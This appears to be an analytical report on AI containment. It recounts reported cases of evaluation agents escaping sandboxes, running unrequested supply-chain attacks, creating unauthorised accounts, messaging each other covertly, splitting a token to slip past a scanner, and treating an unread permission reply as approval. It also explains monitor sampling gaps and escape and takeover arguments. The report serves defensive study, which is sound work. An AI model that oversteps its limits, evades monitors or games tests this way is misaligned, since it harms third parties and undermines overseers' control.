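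AISI discovered this on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran. AISI's written position still described the internet access accurately, but AISI had judged that access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved.

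### One simulation, several models

For a later test, AISI simulated the internet as well, so that no agent could touch a live system. It again switched off the hacking filters and watched for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the software was outside the test's scope. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security. Judging the gap requires the number of runs, because the first two percentages could mean 14 and three completed attacks in 48 runs each, or 28 and six in 96.

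AISI then tightened the instructions to limit the test to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably nobody had read the request. The two older models never asked. A company that counts "the agent asks before acting" as oversight should check whether a person is answering the agent's requests.

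According to AISI, the test's main weakness is that Astra may have detected signs of the simulation and changed its behavior in response. This could have raised the rate if Astra treated its actions as having no real consequences, or lowered it if Astra treated them as possibly monitored.

The 29.2 per cent figure is also not a measure of capability. Completing the attack takes both the skill to do it and the willingness to try, and GPT-5.5 might have lacked either. Anthropic's experience suggests that newer models can be less willing. When Anthropic rebuilt Mythos 5's exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which presumably still had the skill, did so in roughly 30 per cent.

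Another AISI test, reported on 1 December, better separates skill from willingness because AISI had asked the agents to do what they did, which was to take administrative control of part of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. The models still had no login credentials or internet access.

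*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the fault was in the network's own router. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore probably had the same accidental access. If so, that access helped two models take over a network but did not help a third. The result does not show that Astra could defeat a defended company, because Zero Energy was small and had no security staff to respond.

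### What the comparisons support

A misconfiguration like Anthropic's is close to a controlled experiment in which only the AI's position changes. Claude had the same weights and prompt as it would have had in a sealed environment, but the open connection meant it could also damage real companies. A danger rating based only on Claude's capability would have been the same with the connection open or closed. The incidents therefore strongly support the positional account for ordinary harm. They don't show whether position also shifts the critical point, because nothing suggests that Claude could have caused an uncorrectable catastrophe in either case.

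They also don't show how often an open connection leads to a breach. Anthropic searched for runs that had gone wrong. Dividing the few it found by 141,006 would be misleading, because many of those environments may have been sealed as intended.

OpenAI's incident fits the positional account less well, because the agents changed their own position. In the notation used earlier, O(m, p) handles this correctly only if p means the actual environment, including every flaw that nobody had found. No one can list all of those flaws, so for a model that can discover new ones, the written position is only an estimate of p, and usually an incomplete one. A defender of the definition by intelligence could fairly add that less skilled agents would have stayed in the same sandboxes.

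The simulations instead change the model and hold the position fixed. They rule out any view that a position is safe or dangerous regardless of the model in it, but that view is stronger than any of the positional accounts discussed so far. They also don't show that there is a single level of intelligence at which models become dangerous. To find one, AISI would have to test each model in several positions and see whether the position stopped mattering above a certain level of capability.

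After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deliberately varied part of a model's position. It reran ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models have, and measured how often the model attacked infrastructure outside the task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. The change in position alone reduced the model's propensity to attack, but what the model could do if it tried may have been almost the same, so a critical pair would remain critical under the better instructions.

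### Why none of these was a first critical try

People recovered from every one of these events. Hugging Face replaced its credentials, OpenAI shut down the models and began rebuilding the cluster they had compromised, and the public registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's package. Some minor damage was permanent. Nobody can make private data private again after an agent publishes it, and Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to the company it attacked. But none of the events led to a catastrophe or prevented people from correcting the mistake.

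However, a first critical try is defined by what the agents could have done, and agents trying to pass a test reveal only some of that. Hundreds of agents had deep access to another company's systems for about two days and spent that time looking for clues about a scorer. The best evidence that they could not have entrenched themselves is how easily OpenAI removed them once it looked. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. This is reassuring about those agents, but it is weaker evidence about a system that tried to stay, because these agents were not organised to resist removal.

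However, the agents would have had to do much more to cause an uncorrectable catastrophe, such as keep running on machines that neither company controlled while people searched for them. Nothing in these investigations suggests that the agents could do this.

### Signs that a position has drifted

A position drifts when what a system can reach or do comes to differ from what its inventory lists. The incidents left traces that a developer could look for elsewhere.

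| Sign | Where it appeared | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic by a route that the task doesn't need | AISI, 28 July, through an anonymity network | AISI stopped all runs within an hour |
| An agent exploring machines unrelated to its task | OpenAI, 27 June | The test continued |
| Accounts or keys that no person created | OpenAI, 5 July, nine days after agents created the first such account | OpenAI rebuilt the package store, and agents soon got out again |
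| Agents leaving messages for other agents | OpenAI, from 12 May | Security leaders had still not grasped its significance in early July |
| Reasoning that considers whether the target is real | Anthropic, in the runs with Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic found it in a review that began on 23 July |

If a model wonders whether its surroundings are real, somebody should check them rather than rely on the model's answer, because the model may have an interest in reaching a particular one. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet were real, and then convinced itself that it wasn't. When Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, they missed this incident because they accepted its reasoning too.

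A group of tasks that no model solves is another useful sign, and developers can look for it before anything goes wrong. Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from the unsolved fifth of ExploitGym. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. When an agent is still working on a task that no previous attempt has solved, evaluators should check what it is trying.

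The absence of complaints is very weak evidence that agents stayed within their intended environment. The victims in the Anthropic case had not noticed the break-ins, and Hugging Face noticed its own but did not at first know whose agents were responsible.

A developer can also look for drift directly by working from inside the environment and trying to reach something that should be out of reach. Anthropic says that checking every internet route before the tests began could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. AI models can do some of this work. In April, AISI placed an open-source agent in one of its own sandboxes. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. In July, AISI used frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations.

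One such check isn't enough, as the rebuilt package store showed. The developer should repeat the check after every repair and whenever they put a more capable model in an old environment. The model used for the check should be at least as capable as the one that will run there. A sandbox that GPT-5.6 Sol has failed to escape may still have a way out that GPT-6.2 Astra would find.

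## Changing access and permissions to move the threshold

Repairing an environment restores the position the developer intended, but that position may itself be too dangerous. The developer then has to look for a different position p for the same model m, one where O(m, p), the set of outcomes the model could bring about if it tried, no longer includes an uncorrectable catastrophe. Finding one moves the threshold, because a model would have to be more capable to form a critical pair there.

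Some changes make an outcome impossible from p. Others, such as monitoring, only reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. Because "could" in the definition means with a reasonable chance of success, these changes also count, but only if they bring that chance below the assessor's specified level. A better-worded prompt usually has neither effect, because it changes only what the model is inclined to attempt.

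### Refusing a context

The broadest restriction a developer can impose is to refuse to use a model for some kind of work. If a company never lets a model work on its successors, O(m, p) no longer includes the outcomes that begin with that work, such as a fault planted in a later model's training data. The company also loses whatever the model would have contributed, which may be most of the model's value if it is good at AI research.

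A company that restricts a model's deployment to reduce a danger has to restrict it in the context where that danger arises. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause limits misuse by customers, but an unreleased model may still be working on the developer's cluster with the same access as before.

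Developers can also withhold contexts from a model during training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Each environment has its own task, tools and limits, so it is a small deployment context. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused higher-risk environments for its unreleased models for several weeks after the summer's incidents. Meanwhile, it built a classifier, a program that detects attempts to probe or escape an environment, and adapted the classifier so that training would not encourage the model to evade it. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still paused because they needed either a manual review or a newer version of the classifier. Anthropic gave no date for their return.

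In April, Anthropic also froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as broken tasks and ways to earn rewards by cheating, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs.

Keeping a model out of a training environment may change the model as well as its position. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside infrastructure, and it was willing to tamper with its own rewards. Before this training, it misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. So although m and p are separate terms in the notation, m depends partly on the positions in which the model trained.

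A ban can fail without anybody formally lifting it. Staff may run the model through a tool that the ban doesn't cover, or a permitted team may pass the model's output to a forbidden project. The developer can look for this in its records of jobs and training data sources. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### Withholding an affordance

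A developer that wants the work done can still withhold resources the work doesn't need. On a research cluster, the obvious one is internet access. Without it, the model can't send anything out over the network or get help from outside, so O(m, p) no longer includes outcomes that depend on either. It still includes outcomes that happen entirely inside the cluster, such as corrupting a training run.

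In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get online. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and running them with tools. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days, this time without internet access during training.

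OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using several layers of isolation to keep environments offline. OpenAI had its own agents attack these defences, and they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. The agents used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened the network. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open the possibility of a route that was harder to exploit.

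Outsiders have confirmed little of this. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a separate pilot earlier in 2026. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

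An offline agent can't look up current documentation or install new software unless somebody has stored a copy for it. An agent that learns to browse using saved pages may also do worse on live ones. In August, after an earlier round of security work on its research environments, OpenAI said that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Any traffic leaving an offline environment shows that the barrier has failed. After saving an offline copy of the web, a developer could also test for leaks by publishing a made-up fact on an outside website. If an agent later mentions the fact, either the agent has gained access to the outside web or somebody has brought the information in.

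### Narrowing a permission

If the work does require an affordance, the developer can still limit what the model may do with it by applying the principle of least privilege to each action. For example, a coding agent may need to read a shared dataset but have no reason to edit it. Removing its write permission prevents outcomes that depend on altering the data, though outcomes that depend on knowing its contents remain possible.

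Whether the restriction works depends on how well the developer enforces it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in it and then published its results on GitHub. Earlier models had stopped trying when they were blocked, so their failure to get out had been poor evidence that the sandbox was secure.

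The leak did no great harm, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although OpenAI quickly closed the submission, other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cite it.

Permissions can also be limited in time. Standing access stays in place whether or not a current job requires it, and Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts that have it for systems containing weights or customer data. If access expires with each job, an agent that misbehaves later has less access to misuse.

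Narrow permissions cause frequent small delays. Jobs stop halfway because nobody predicted which permissions they would need, and staff get tired of granting requests. Stix and colleagues recommend weighing the benefit of a wider permission against the human oversight it removes. They also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. A developer should therefore be suspicious if an agent's permissions grow but never shrink, if staff approve requests within seconds, or if the agent wrote the only justification on file.

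### Requiring several people to approve access to weights

A model's weights need stricter protection than most files because anyone who steals them can skip nearly all the work of building the model. A 2024 report on securing weights by RAND, an American research organisation, cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

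Most uses of the weights don't require flexible read access to all of them. Someone who sends a model a question needs only the answer. RAND therefore suggests copy-resistant interfaces, which would let people and programs use a model without being able to copy it easily. A few jobs, such as moving a model to a new cluster, need the whole file. For those, a developer can require two or more people to approve each request, so that no single account can release the weights.

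According to RAND, the size of frontier models, which take up terabytes of storage, also makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the cluster allows at most 10 gigabytes of outgoing data a day. Copying the model out would take 200 days. Even if an agent could compress the file to a tenth of its size, it would need 20 days, during which somebody might notice. These figures are hypothetical, and the limit would not stop a person from carrying out a copy on a disk.

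These measures remove the outcomes that require a copy of the weights outside the company's control, and they make it harder to start an unmonitored copy inside the company. They may not prevent tampering. RAND deliberately doesn't cover how to protect a model's integrity, so a company could follow all its advice on theft and still let an agent corrupt the next model's training data.

Researchers who study a model's internal workings would probably lose the most time, because they may need to read large parts of the weights. Anthropic has accepted a longer delay than that, partly to protect its weights better. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. It has also begun to require tightly restricted clusters for training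 and running its most sensitive models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay of at least six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Approval by several people fails when it becomes a formality. The records might show the same two colleagues approving every request within a minute. The security team can test approvers by occasionally submitting a request without a good reason and seeing whether anyone refuses it. If agents run under employees' accounts, an agent with access to two of them might approve its own request, which is harder to notice. Each approval should therefore require something an agent can't operate, such as a physical key.

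### Shortening unreviewed runs

Sometimes an agent can't do its job without a permission that it could also use for harm. The company then has to check how the agent uses the permission. How well this works depends heavily on how many actions the harm requires.

Suppose reviewers check a share f of an agent's actions, chosen at random, and a harm needs k actions. The chance that they review none of those actions is

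(1 - f)^k

The following table is arithmetic, with no data behind it.

| Actions the harm needs | Reviewers check 10% | Reviewers check 50% | Reviewers check 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 12% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

Reviewing half the actions is a good defence against a harm that takes five steps, but it misses a one-step harm half the time. To cut the chance of a miss to 1 per cent, reviewers would have to check about 60 per cent of actions for the five-step harm and 99 per cent for the one-step harm. If one action is enough for a catastrophe, the developer should remove the permission rather than review a sample of its uses. If the developer can't remove it, a person should approve that action every time.

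Reviewing only a sample of actions is less effective when agents make repeated attempts. If reviewers check 90 per cent of actions and agents make 20 separate attempts at a harm that needs one action, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one attempt escapes review. The company can avoid this only by stopping the other agents after it catches the first.

The formula assumes that reviewers sample each action independently and recognise any harmful action they see in time to stop it, but neither assumption is safe. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A transcript records a whole run, so if reviewers sample a tenth of the transcripts and all five harmful actions are in the same one, they miss all five 90 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent if they sampled each action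 independently.

Coverage can also be uneven. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on internal deployments of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not cover every job that used tools. A high average f does not protect against an agent in a job that nobody reviews. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

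If reviewers recognise only one in five of the harmful actions they see, checking half the actions is only as good as checking a tenth of them perfectly, and a five-step harm again escapes 59 per cent of the time. It could escape more often if each step looks innocent by itself, because the same reviewer may then misjudge all five. In an example from OpenAI, a model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when its program ran. A monitor that looked only for complete tokens could not detect this. OpenAI's newer monitor follows the whole run and can pause it.

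Late review is harder to fix with better reviewers. When Anthropic's models got into outside systems during tests, the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A reviewer who reads the log at the end of such a session can't prevent anything in it. Shorter runs prevent outcomes that take more actions than the agent can complete before someone checks its work. Anthropic's new classifier for tests goes further by checking for escape attempts as they happen. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

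Monitoring interrupts long-running agents, which are useful mainly because people can leave them alone. Someone who has to check half-finished work every hour may prefer to do it themselves. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitor cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less. A company that does this should retest the monitor on known failures after each change to check that it still catches them.

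The company can also plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions and count how many it misses. For real incidents, it should record the delay between the action and its discovery. Keeping runs short can also fail as a safeguard if an agent leaves notes or passwords in shared storage, because the next run can then continue the plan. Clearing the storage between runs would prevent this, but the agent would also lose its legitimate notes.

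### Staging internal use

A company can give a few staff limited access to a new model and expand its use as they learn how it behaves. OpenAI did this with the model that published its contest results on GitHub. The model could work by itself for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests, so the company paused access.

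OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, added a monitor that follows whole runs, and gave users better ways to inspect what the model was doing. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI restored limited access. By 20 July, when it published this account, it had observed no serious circumvention for several weeks.

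The replay is encouraging but modest evidence, since the set was small and a model may not act the same way twice. The missed actions are also less reassuring than "low severity" suggests. In one, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines and failed because it lacked access. In another, it ran a command that would have shut down every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but by luck the command timed out. With wider permissions, the same mistakes could have been much more serious, so OpenAI would have to repeat the test before giving the model more access.

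Staging removes outcomes from O(m, p) only until the next stage begins, but it gives the company time to learn about the model while mistakes still do little harm. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release checks did not warn it of misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed, which is a good reason to base decisions to widen access on real use as well as tests.

Anthropic is trying a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making the next generation more capable. Staff may use the model for safety and security research during this period, once Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use. The model therefore has no approved way to influence its successors' capabilities during the wait. But a model that does safety research may have access to monitors, tests or even weights, so the exempted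 work needs its own inventory of what the model can access.

Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company keeps to the 14 days, and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. Both points seem right as things stand. An outside evaluator with access to the job records could check the first fairly easily, but deciding what counts as safety research would still require judgement.

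Inside the company, staging has failed if access widens on the planned date regardless of what staff have found. A more worrying sign is a serious failure just after an expansion, following several stages without serious problems. That would suggest the early stages were too unlike the later ones for the company to learn much from them.

### Strengthening the rest of the world

O(m, p) also depends on the world outside the company. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith wants to keep that world strong enough to resist any single AI. A developer can contribute to this but can't do it alone.

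OpenAI did so on a small scale in the autumn, when its agents were attacking its own defences. They found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that would let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the flaw was a security risk, but there had been no new release. After OpenAI reported the flaw, Brotli's developers released updated versions. No AI can use the flaw against a system that has installed one of them, even if OpenAI doesn't know that the AI exists.

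Carlsmith suggests that AI systems that are not agents could do some of the defending, along with ordinary tools whose properties people can verify, such as software patches. This would reduce the world's reliance on AI agents that might themselves join an attack, though some defences may still need agents.

The burden falls on everyone who has to install the repairs, and the search for flaws is itself dangerous because an attacker could use the results. Slow installation is the easiest failure to see. It is harder to tell whether frontier models still succeed in simulated attacks on typical companies after those companies have improved their defences. If they do, a developer shouldn't count on defences outside its cluster to contain a model that escapes.

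### Moving the coding agent below the threshold

The invented coding agent on the developer's cluster can edit experiments, launch jobs and read weights. Suppose its assessor has found three ways it could cause an uncorrectable catastrophe. The agent could send the weights outside the cluster and continue operating there. It could start an unmonitored copy on the cluster and entrench it so that staff couldn't shut it down. Or it could corrupt both the training and the tests of a successor that many people will rely on. The agent can also mislead the monitor that reads its job logs, so the assessor doesn't count that monitor as a safeguard for now.

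The company makes the following changes in order.

| Change | What it removes | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent works only on small experimental models that nobody will deploy, and has its own storage | Direct tampering with a successor | Tamper indirectly, if staff copy its code into the main training run |
| 2. The company blocks all outside connections and has an equally capable model try to get out | Sending weights out over the network | Start a hidden copy inside |
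| 3. The agent can launch only approved types of job, with a fixed allowance of processors that expires each evening | A copy that keeps running and spreads | Read the weights, and run a copy within its allowance until evening |
| 4. The weights go behind an interface that returns only outputs, and two people must approve any full copy | Starting a private copy from the file | Misuse the interface, which records every query |
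| 5. A new monitor, on machines the agent can't reach, checks actions before they take effect, and an independent reviewer approves any code that leaves the agent's storage | Most harm before the first check, and most indirect tampering | Harm that both the monitor and the reviewer fail to recognise |

The pair is still critical after the first two changes because the agent could start a hidden copy. The third and fourth changes deal with that copy, but the pair may remain critical because a researcher who likes the agent's code could paste it into the main training run, allowing the agent to influence the successor. Only the fifth change prevents this, and only if the reviewer would recognise a deliberate fault. If the assessor doubts that, staff should rewrite the code themselves or leave it out of any model intended for deployment.

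Some of the changes also protect against failures in the others. If somebody reopens an outside connection by mistake, the agent still can't read the weights file it would need to send. If the interface leaks weights, the closed network keeps them inside the cluster. The assessor should test each barrier with the others switched off, because one working barrier could otherwise hide another's failure. These tests should run in a copy of the cluster that contains nothing valuable.

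In the earlier table of invented models, Model B was critical on the reviewed cluster but not in the chat window. These changes put an agent like B between those two cases. It can still write and run research code all day, but it is less useful to the company because methods that work on small models may not work on large ones, and staff have to transfer the good ones by hand. If the company wants to regain some of that usefulness, it should first restore access whose misuse it could reverse, such as a larger allowance of processors. It should restore permission to read the weights last, because it may never recover a copy that has left its systems.

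## How far restrictions hold as capability grows

The changes to the cluster might contain a coding agent with Model B's abilities but not one with Model C's. A more capable agent could explain its code so persuasively that the independent reviewer approves a deliberate fault, or it could find an outside connection that the company's tests missed. If a capable enough model can always improve its position in these ways, then position depends on capability, and defining danger by level of intelligence is right for the models that matter most.

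### Capability as a source of access

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this objection in a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He imagines people keeping a superintelligent AI in a box, meaning a secure software environment, and concludes that "sooner or later, it will out." Human hackers find bugs all the time, so he doubts anyone could be confident that the AI wouldn't. Unplugging the network cable helps less than it seems to, because human hackers also get past such gaps by talking employees into handing over their account details. The AI might also send radio signals by manipulating its own circuits, or pretend to malfunction and then manipulate the programmers who look inside. Or it might stay in the box and give people the design of a useful technology with a hidden side effect.

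Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter on restrictions on AI. According to *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, an AI in a box has to interact with the world to be useful, and small interactions are hard to eliminate. Withholding information may not work either, since a strong AI could infer a lot from very little. Another summary of the chapter, published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, adds that developers would have to impose the restrictions before the AI became superintelligent, because afterwards they might be unable to.

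Some of this has already happened. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws, and a Mythos 5 agent tried social engineering but failed. But none of these models was close to superintelligent.

Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence will get out "sooner or later" is stronger than the claim that nobody should be confident of containing it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of getting out each month. If that chance stays the same, the AI has a 45 per cent chance of getting out within five years and a 70 per cent chance within ten. But if repairs halve the monthly chance every month, the chance that it ever gets out stays below 2 per cent. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on the AI finding new ways out about as fast as people close the old ones. It is reasonable to expect that of a superintelligence, but a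 model only somewhat more capable than its guards might or might not manage it.

Carlsmith stated the objection more precisely in a 2025 essay on controlling the options open to AI systems. Like the positional accounts, he treats an AI's options as the product of its capabilities and its environment, which includes both the setting where the developer intends to run it and the rest of the world. But he thinks the core difficulty is that advanced AIs may gain power through "superhuman strategies", which people either could not have devised or cannot recognise as harmful while the AI is carrying them out. If a strategy has both features, people can't block it beforehand or catch it in progress.

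Either feature can occur without the other. OpenAI had not expected its agents to use a package store as a message board, but responders understood what the agents were doing once they looked. Carlsmith gives an example of the reverse, in which a museum hires a skilled robber to protect a painting from another robber who is no better than he is. The hired robber could have thought of any of the thefts himself, but there are far too many to block, and most of them look innocent until the painting has gone. The guards' list of blocked routes can therefore be incomplete even if an AI is no cleverer than they are.

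The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that people fail to foresee what agents will do. They are much weaker evidence about strategies people can't recognise. People can't report attacks they don't notice, so the lack of known cases is not very reassuring.

Having an equally capable model try to break out of the cluster is worth doing, but a failed attempt wouldn't prove that the cluster is secure. Carlsmith points out that one prisoner's failure to escape is imperfect evidence about another who is roughly as clever, because the second may think of something the first did not. If the test is run in a copy of the cluster, the copy may also lack the feature that a superintelligence would exploit, because its builders didn't know the feature mattered.

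Carlsmith doesn't rule out restricting a superintelligence through its environment in principle. He thinks people would need superhuman help to anticipate or recognise its strategies, and that this help would have to come from a safe source. If it came from other AIs that people couldn't trust, those AIs might collude with the one they were guarding, perhaps in ways people also couldn't recognise. He recommends being very sceptical of any plan that depends on such restrictions working.

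I think the objection succeeds against any plan to contain a superintelligence by position alone, with only human help. It doesn't refute the definition by position, since that definition already counts whatever a model can reach from where it starts. But for a model like C, the definition would no longer help a developer choose between positions.

### What restrictions can still do

Carlsmith's first reply is that restrictions may only have to hold for weaker systems, provided these are still useful. His March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" of AI capability, where systems could greatly improve society's ability to handle AI but could not disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. A developer can therefore extend the sweet spot to more capable models by tightening restrictions. But if the restrictions also make models less useful, the weakest models in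 the sweet spot may no longer help enough to belong there. For example, the coding agent that is allowed to work only on small experimental models is safer partly because it can do less.

Carlsmith is not sure that people will get much use from the sweet spot, and doubts that it would last long. One problem he raises is that AI abilities are uneven, so well before a system is superintelligent, it could devise strategies that people can't detect. AI in late 2026 may be better at attacking networks than at research. GPT-6 Astra could take over AISI's simulated company network, though no staff were defending it, while METR thought AI still needed people for the most important contributions to model training. A model with this imbalance will need strict confinement before it can do the research that would make the confinement worthwhile.

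The second reply is that restrictions can help even when a rogue option stays open. Carlsmith thinks of an AI as comparing its best rogue option with its best alternative. The rogue option's appeal depends on its chance of success, how much the AI wants the power, how much it dislikes the means it would need, and how much it dislikes failing.

A simplified version makes this easier to see. Let s be the value the AI places on succeeding, f the value it places on failing, and c the value it places on cooperating. If it has a chance q of success and simply maximises expected value, it goes rogue when

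qs + (1 - q)f > c

or, as long as it prefers success to failure, when q is greater than (c - f)/(s - f). Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperation 40. It will then go rogue only if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. A restriction that lowers the chance from 60 to 30 per cent makes it cooperate, although the rogue option is still there. But if cooperation is worth only 1, the AI goes rogue at any chance above 1 per cent, and the same restriction doesn't change its decision. People are still better off, because the attempt now fails 70 per cent of the time instead of 40.

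The deterrent effect depends on the AI's motives, which people may not know. Carlsmith also suggests raising c by making cooperation more attractive. For example, a society might give AIs legal protections. These would mostly benefit AIs that cooperate, because an AI that seized power would probably destroy the legal order that protected it. He is most hopeful about this for weaker AIs, since a sufficiently dominant superintelligence could take whatever people offered it. He also notes that an AI has to believe the offer, and that people have already made false offers to AIs. He is very wary of threatening AIs, partly for moral reasons and partly because he thinks conflicts between powerful agents who threaten each other are among the worst ways the future could go.

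A third reply is that people can use the time that restrictions gain. The guide *Superintelligence 13* raises the worry that restrictions mainly delay the danger, since a careful developer may keep its AI confined only until someone less careful builds an unconfined one. In the discussion below the guide, a self-described political scientist complains that people who write about controlling AI say "we" as though there were one side, when there are many competing sides with different procedures and secrets from one another. The guide allows that the worry may be too pessimistic, because a restricted AI might be nearly as useful as an unrestricted one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

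A year gained by restrictions is worth much less if AIs spend most of it making their successors more capable. Carlsmith argues in *AI for AI safety* that large amounts of AI labour will, by default, massively speed up progress in capabilities. He expects disaster if safety research can't benefit to a comparable degree, at least if the safety problem is fairly hard and nobody slows capabilities down much. Anthropic puts safety's share of its research computing at about 6 per cent, and that figure would have to be far too low for safety to be getting even half.

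Carlsmith concludes that restricting an AI's options is most promising for earlier systems. He thinks people will probably also need a mature science of controlling AI motives by the time they build full superintelligences. He would work on both from the start, as far as possible, so that each protects against failures in the other. But he thinks any heavy reliance on restricting options should be temporary, and that people will need some success with motives well before superintelligence.

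On this view, reliable evidence about AI systems' motives is needed before the restrictions stop working, and nobody knows when that will be. The record so far isn't encouraging. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not detect misalignment as severe as its later incidents revealed.

### Access that people grant because it pays

A restriction that no AI could break will still fail if its owner lifts it. Stix and colleagues recommend restricting context, affordances and permissions now, but they expect this to become harder as AI improves, because every restriction also limits what a system can earn or win for its owner. Their argument for an eventual "state of vulnerability" goes roughly like this:

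1. AI capabilities will keep growing, including those that could help a system escape control.
2. Giving AI wider access will bring growing economic and strategic benefits, so people will grant it, even in high-stakes contexts.
3. So society will eventually reach a state in which some system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause loss of control once something goes wrong.
4. Something will eventually go wrong, through either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a fault in a system whose goals are what people intended.
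5. So loss of control will eventually happen, unless people manage to hold it off indefinitely.

The first premise has the best evidence. Stix and colleagues base it on several years of measured progress. That trend could stop, but it hasn't yet, and METR's later estimate for Anthropic's models suggests that progress has since sped up.

The argument for the second premise is mainly about incentives. People might grant too much access because they misjudge the system, accept the risk in return for its usefulness, or have to keep up with competitors. Anthropic's rapid handover of research to Claude fits this argument, since it would be hard to achieve without giving Claude access to the work. But OpenAI and Anthropic also took some access away from their models in 2026, after incidents. There is therefore some evidence for the premise in the short run, but the claim that economic pressure always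 overcomes restrictions eventually is conjecture.

The third step requires capability and access to rise far enough in the same system before anything stops them, and nobody knows how far that is. Stix and colleagues also allow for a second route, in which an AI gets the missing access by itself. That route brings back the first objection, with the same uncertainty about when it would apply.

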